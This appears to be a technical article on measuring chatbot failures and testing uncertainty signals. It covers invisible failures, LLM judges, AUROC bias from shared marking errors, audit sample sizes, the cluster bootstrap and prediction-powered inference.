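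Many failures draw no reaction from the user. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It labelled 62,557 as failures, and in 79% of these the user gave no overt sign of a problem. However, 63% of the conversations had only one turn, so those users never wrote a second message. In longer conversations, users gave no sign in 50% of failures. When newer models answered 2,000 of the single-turn requests again, failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But no user saw the new replies, so nobody could have complained.

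An operator who counts a reply as correct whenever the user doesn't object will count every unnoticed error as correct. Users are probably least likely to notice a plausible falsehood that the model states confidently, and agreement between samples tends to miss the same kind of error. A signal could therefore predict complaints well and still miss the errors that matter most.

### Task outcomes

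Outcomes such as a program passing its tests or a refund reaching the customer's account are stronger evidence than a remark in the chat. But an outcome usually results from the whole conversation, so it does not show which turn went wrong.

Failing a task also differs from saying something false. *EduWild* (2026) examined 900 conversations with educational chatbots that teachers had configured. According to a model judge calibrated against people, the chatbots skipped a required step in 53.8% of conversations and gave incorrect content in 10.1%. For example, a tutor that gives the right answer at once, when the teacher wanted it to offer hints first, has failed the task without making a factual error. A signal that detects false statements could therefore predict incorrect content well but skipped steps badly, so the operator has to decide which failure the signal should predict before choosing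 an outcome to test it on. Completion labels, such as the end tag learned from conversation logs, don't show whether either failure occurred.

### Another model's verdict

A second model can grade every reply in a log cheaply. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven automatic grading methods with human grades on 450 answers, and model judges agreed with people best. But those judges only had to compare each answer with a reference answer. Live conversations have no reference answers, so a judge has to work out the right answer itself.

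Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how well Gemini 3.1 Pro judges replies without reference answers. They inserted errors into good replies, for example by changing a database command so that it deleted all user accounts instead of only the inactive ones. A model then tried to improve each faulty reply, once with simulated user feedback and once without. For the cases in which only the version with feedback had fixed the error, they asked Gemini which version was better, allowing it to declare a tie. Gemini chose the fixed version in 80.9% of cases when a small model had written both versions, but in only 54.6% when a larger model had.

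With real feedback from chat logs, the judge chose the fixed version in 54% and 34% of cases. These figures are less certain because the automatic check of whether a reply was fixed agreed poorly with people. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.24 on the real cases and 0.81 on the inserted errors.

The judge's mistakes may also overlap with the chatbot's. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash chose the fixed version in 87.7% of cases where it could repair the error unaided, but in 72.2% of cases where it needed feedback. If one model both writes and judges the replies, it may approve its own confident mistakes, which makes the signal appear to have ranked those replies correctly. A judge from a different model family reduces this risk, and including the user's next message gives the judge information it could not produce itself. These messages still need filtering, because another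 model classified only 47.9% of the real feedback as relevant to everyone who asks the same question. The rest was personal, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan.

Agreement between two judges is limited evidence that either is right. In Potts and Sudhof's study, two models labeling failures had a kappa of 0.84 when both read the same model-written summary of each conversation, but 0.62 when they worked from the transcripts. The shared summary probably accounts for part of the difference.

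### How shared errors make a signal look better

Marking errors do not always favour particular signals. Santilli and colleagues prove that if the errors are unrelated to the signal, they pull AUROC towards 0.5 but leave the order of the signals unchanged on average, provided the marks are better than chance. Their formula simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of replies marked right that really are right, and b is the share of replies marked wrong that really are wrong. Suppose 20 of 200 replies are wrong, and a judge catches 16 of them but also flags 10 correct replies. Then a is 0.98 and b is 0.62, so a signal with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have one of about 0.68.

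The ranking of signals can change when the same property affects both a signal and the marking errors. Reply length is the best-documented example. The probability of a whole reply falls with each extra token, and some marking methods based on word overlap penalise long answers even when they are right.

The next table uses invented numbers. Long and short replies are wrong equally often, but the marker rejects 30 long replies that are correct. Signal A depends only on length and flags every long reply. Signal B ignores length and flags 80% of the wrong replies and 20% of the right ones.

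| Invented data | Replies | Truly wrong | Marked wrong | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short replies | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 26 |
| Long replies | 100 | 10 | 40 | 100 | 26 |

Signal A has an AUROC of 0.50 against the truth, which is no better than chance, and signal B has 0.80. Against the marks, A has 0.70 and B has 0.62, so the operator would choose A.

Santilli and colleagues found the same effect in real data, using eight uncertainty methods, four models and four question sets. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive with proper uncertainty methods when answers were graded by word overlap or text similarity. The counts ranked last when model judges did the grading.

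An operator can check for this by comparing replies of similar length. In the invented example, signal A has the same value for every long reply, so its AUROC among long replies is 0.50. User reactions need the same check, since long replies may attract more requests for shorter ones. Turn number also matters because feedback is more common later in a conversation, so a signal that rises over time would appear to predict feedback. These comparisons remove only the influences the operator thinks to check.

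### How many turns to mark

People's marks are the best standard available, but they are expensive. The marked turns must be a random sample, because if people check only the turns that the signal flags, the operator never learns how many errors the signal misses. The markers should not see the signal's value, because it could influence their verdicts.

Suppose people mark 200 independent turns and find 20 errors. The error rate is 10%, and its approximate 95% interval is

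0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 0.10 ± 0.042

or about 6% to 14%. If each turn takes five minutes to check, this costs 17 hours of work.

A sample with only 20 errors is enough to tell whether errors are rare or common, but not to compare signals, because the precision of AUROC depends mainly on the number of errors. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.70 measured on this sample has a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.83. If a second signal's true AUROC is 0.05 higher and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 290 errors, or 2,900 marked turns and 240 hours of work.

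Comparing the signals separately at each turn number further multiplies the number of marks needed. If the 200 marks are spread evenly over the first ten turns, each turn number has 20 marks and about two errors. The standard error of an AUROC of 0.70 is then about 0.22, so the estimate is almost uninformative. Detecting a difference of 0.05 at all ten turns would take about 29,000 marks. A small audit should therefore pool the turns or concentrate on one or two turn numbers chosen in advance.

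### Turns of one conversation are not independent

These calculations assume that each marked turn provides separate evidence. But one early misunderstanding in a conversation can cause ten wrong replies. If all 20 errors came from two such conversations, the operator would have seen only two separate failures.

The design effect measures how much information is lost because turns in the same conversation are correlated. *GYROval* (2026), a language model benchmark, gives the standard formula, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of turns marked per conversation and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 conversations of ten turns each and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The 200 turns therefore give about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the interval for the error rate widens from 6–14% to about 2–18%.

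The simplest remedy is to mark one random turn from each of 200 conversations. The result is then an average over conversations, in which long ones count no more than short ones. If the audit has several turns per conversation, a procedure called the cluster bootstrap accounts for the dependence:

1. From the k marked conversations, draw k at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
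2. Keep all the marked turns of each conversation drawn, and compute the result of interest, such as the difference in AUROC between two signals.
3. Repeat this about 2,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Drawing whole conversations instead of single turns keeps errors from the same conversation together. Otherwise, ten errors from one bad conversation would count as ten separate events, and the interval would be too narrow. The method needs enough conversations, and *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as a common minimum for related methods.

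*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) tested for links between 66 measurements of each turn and labels for problems such as manipulative replies, using 202 conversations with 11,639 turns. When all turns counted as independent, 65 links were statistically significant. Of these, 30 (46.2%) were no longer significant after a correction that included resampling whole conversations. Some of those 30 may still be real, because the stricter test also misses more real links. One of the four users supplied 79.1% of the turns, so the 46.2% figure may not apply elsewhere. On three public collections of conversations, between 0% and 5.3% of the links failed the stricter test.

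Resampling corrects the margin of error, but it does not show whether a signal identifies the right turn. In Schessl's data, one measurement had a correlation of 0.186 with manipulative replies over all turns, but only 0.024 after subtracting each conversation's average from both variables. The measurement mostly separated conversations with many manipulative replies from those with few, and it hardly identified the turns where they occurred. An operator who wants to trigger a reset or a question at a particular turn should therefore also compare turns within the same conversation.

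### Correcting many automatic marks with a few human ones

An operator with 200 human marks may also have thousands of automatic ones. Treating the automatic marks as correct is risky, even if they agree well with the human marks. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that statistical tests on raw judge scores produced too many false findings. For many measures of agreement between numeric scores, the risk of false findings was highest when agreement was almost perfect. One likely reason is that a small systematic bias is easier to mistake for a real difference when there is little random noise.

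Prediction-powered inference uses the human marks to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. The method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For an error rate, the estimate is

judge's error rate on the unmarked turns − (judge's error rate − people's error rate, both on the marked turns)

The earlier judge flagged 26 of the 200 marked turns, while people found errors in 20. It therefore estimated an error rate of 13%, which was 3 points too high. If it flags 14% of another 10,000 turns, subtracting those 3 points gives a corrected estimate of 11%.

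The margin of error is 1.96 × √(v/n + w/N), where n is the number of turns marked by people, N is the number marked only by the judge, v is the variance of the difference between the judge's marks and people's, and w is the variance of the judge's marks. When the log is large, w/N is close to zero, so precision depends on how often the judge and people disagree. A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than the human marks alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by adjusting the weight given to the judge's marks.

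The next table gives the margins for two invented judges, in percentage points.

| Judge | Errors caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 180 | Squared correlation with people | Human marks only | Original method | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 16 | 10 | 0.44 | ±4.2 | ±3.7 | ±3.1 |
| Worse | 10 | 20 | 0.11 | ±4.2 | ±5.4 | ±3.9 |

With PPI++, the better judge's 10,000 marks are worth about 150 extra human marks, and collecting those would take more than 12 hours. The worse judge adds little. This fits Arawjo's rule of thumb that a judge's squared correlation should be at least 0.4 for it to be worthwhile, and that below 0.2 it is too poor to use.

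*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the correction to AUROC, so an operator can use it to test an uncertainty signal. For example, a signal might have an AUROC of 0.70 against the human marks. Against the judge's marks, it might have 0.78 on the same turns and 0.80 on the whole log. With a weight of 0.5 on the automatic marks, the corrected value is 0.70 + 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.78) = 0.71. A bias that the judge and the signal share, such as one from reply length, raises both AUROCs measured against the judge's marks, so the subtraction largely removes it.

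The correction works only if the marked turns come from the same mix of conversations as the rest of the log, or if the operator adjusts for the difference, which Zou and colleagues also show how to do. A conformal cut-off calibrated on the same marks would need a similar match. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that intervals become too narrow if the model producing the automatic marks was fitted to the audited data, so an operator should not refine the judge's instructions on the 200 turns used to correct it. The basic formula also treats turns as independent, which is another reason to mark only one turn per conversation.

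The method is still weak when the sample of human marks is small. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human marks, but at an error rate of 10%, 15 marks would contain only one or two errors, far too few to estimate AUROC. Adding automatic marks also cannot correct mistakes in the human marks. If people accept a convincing false answer, the method treats it as true and counts the judge as wrong for rejecting it.
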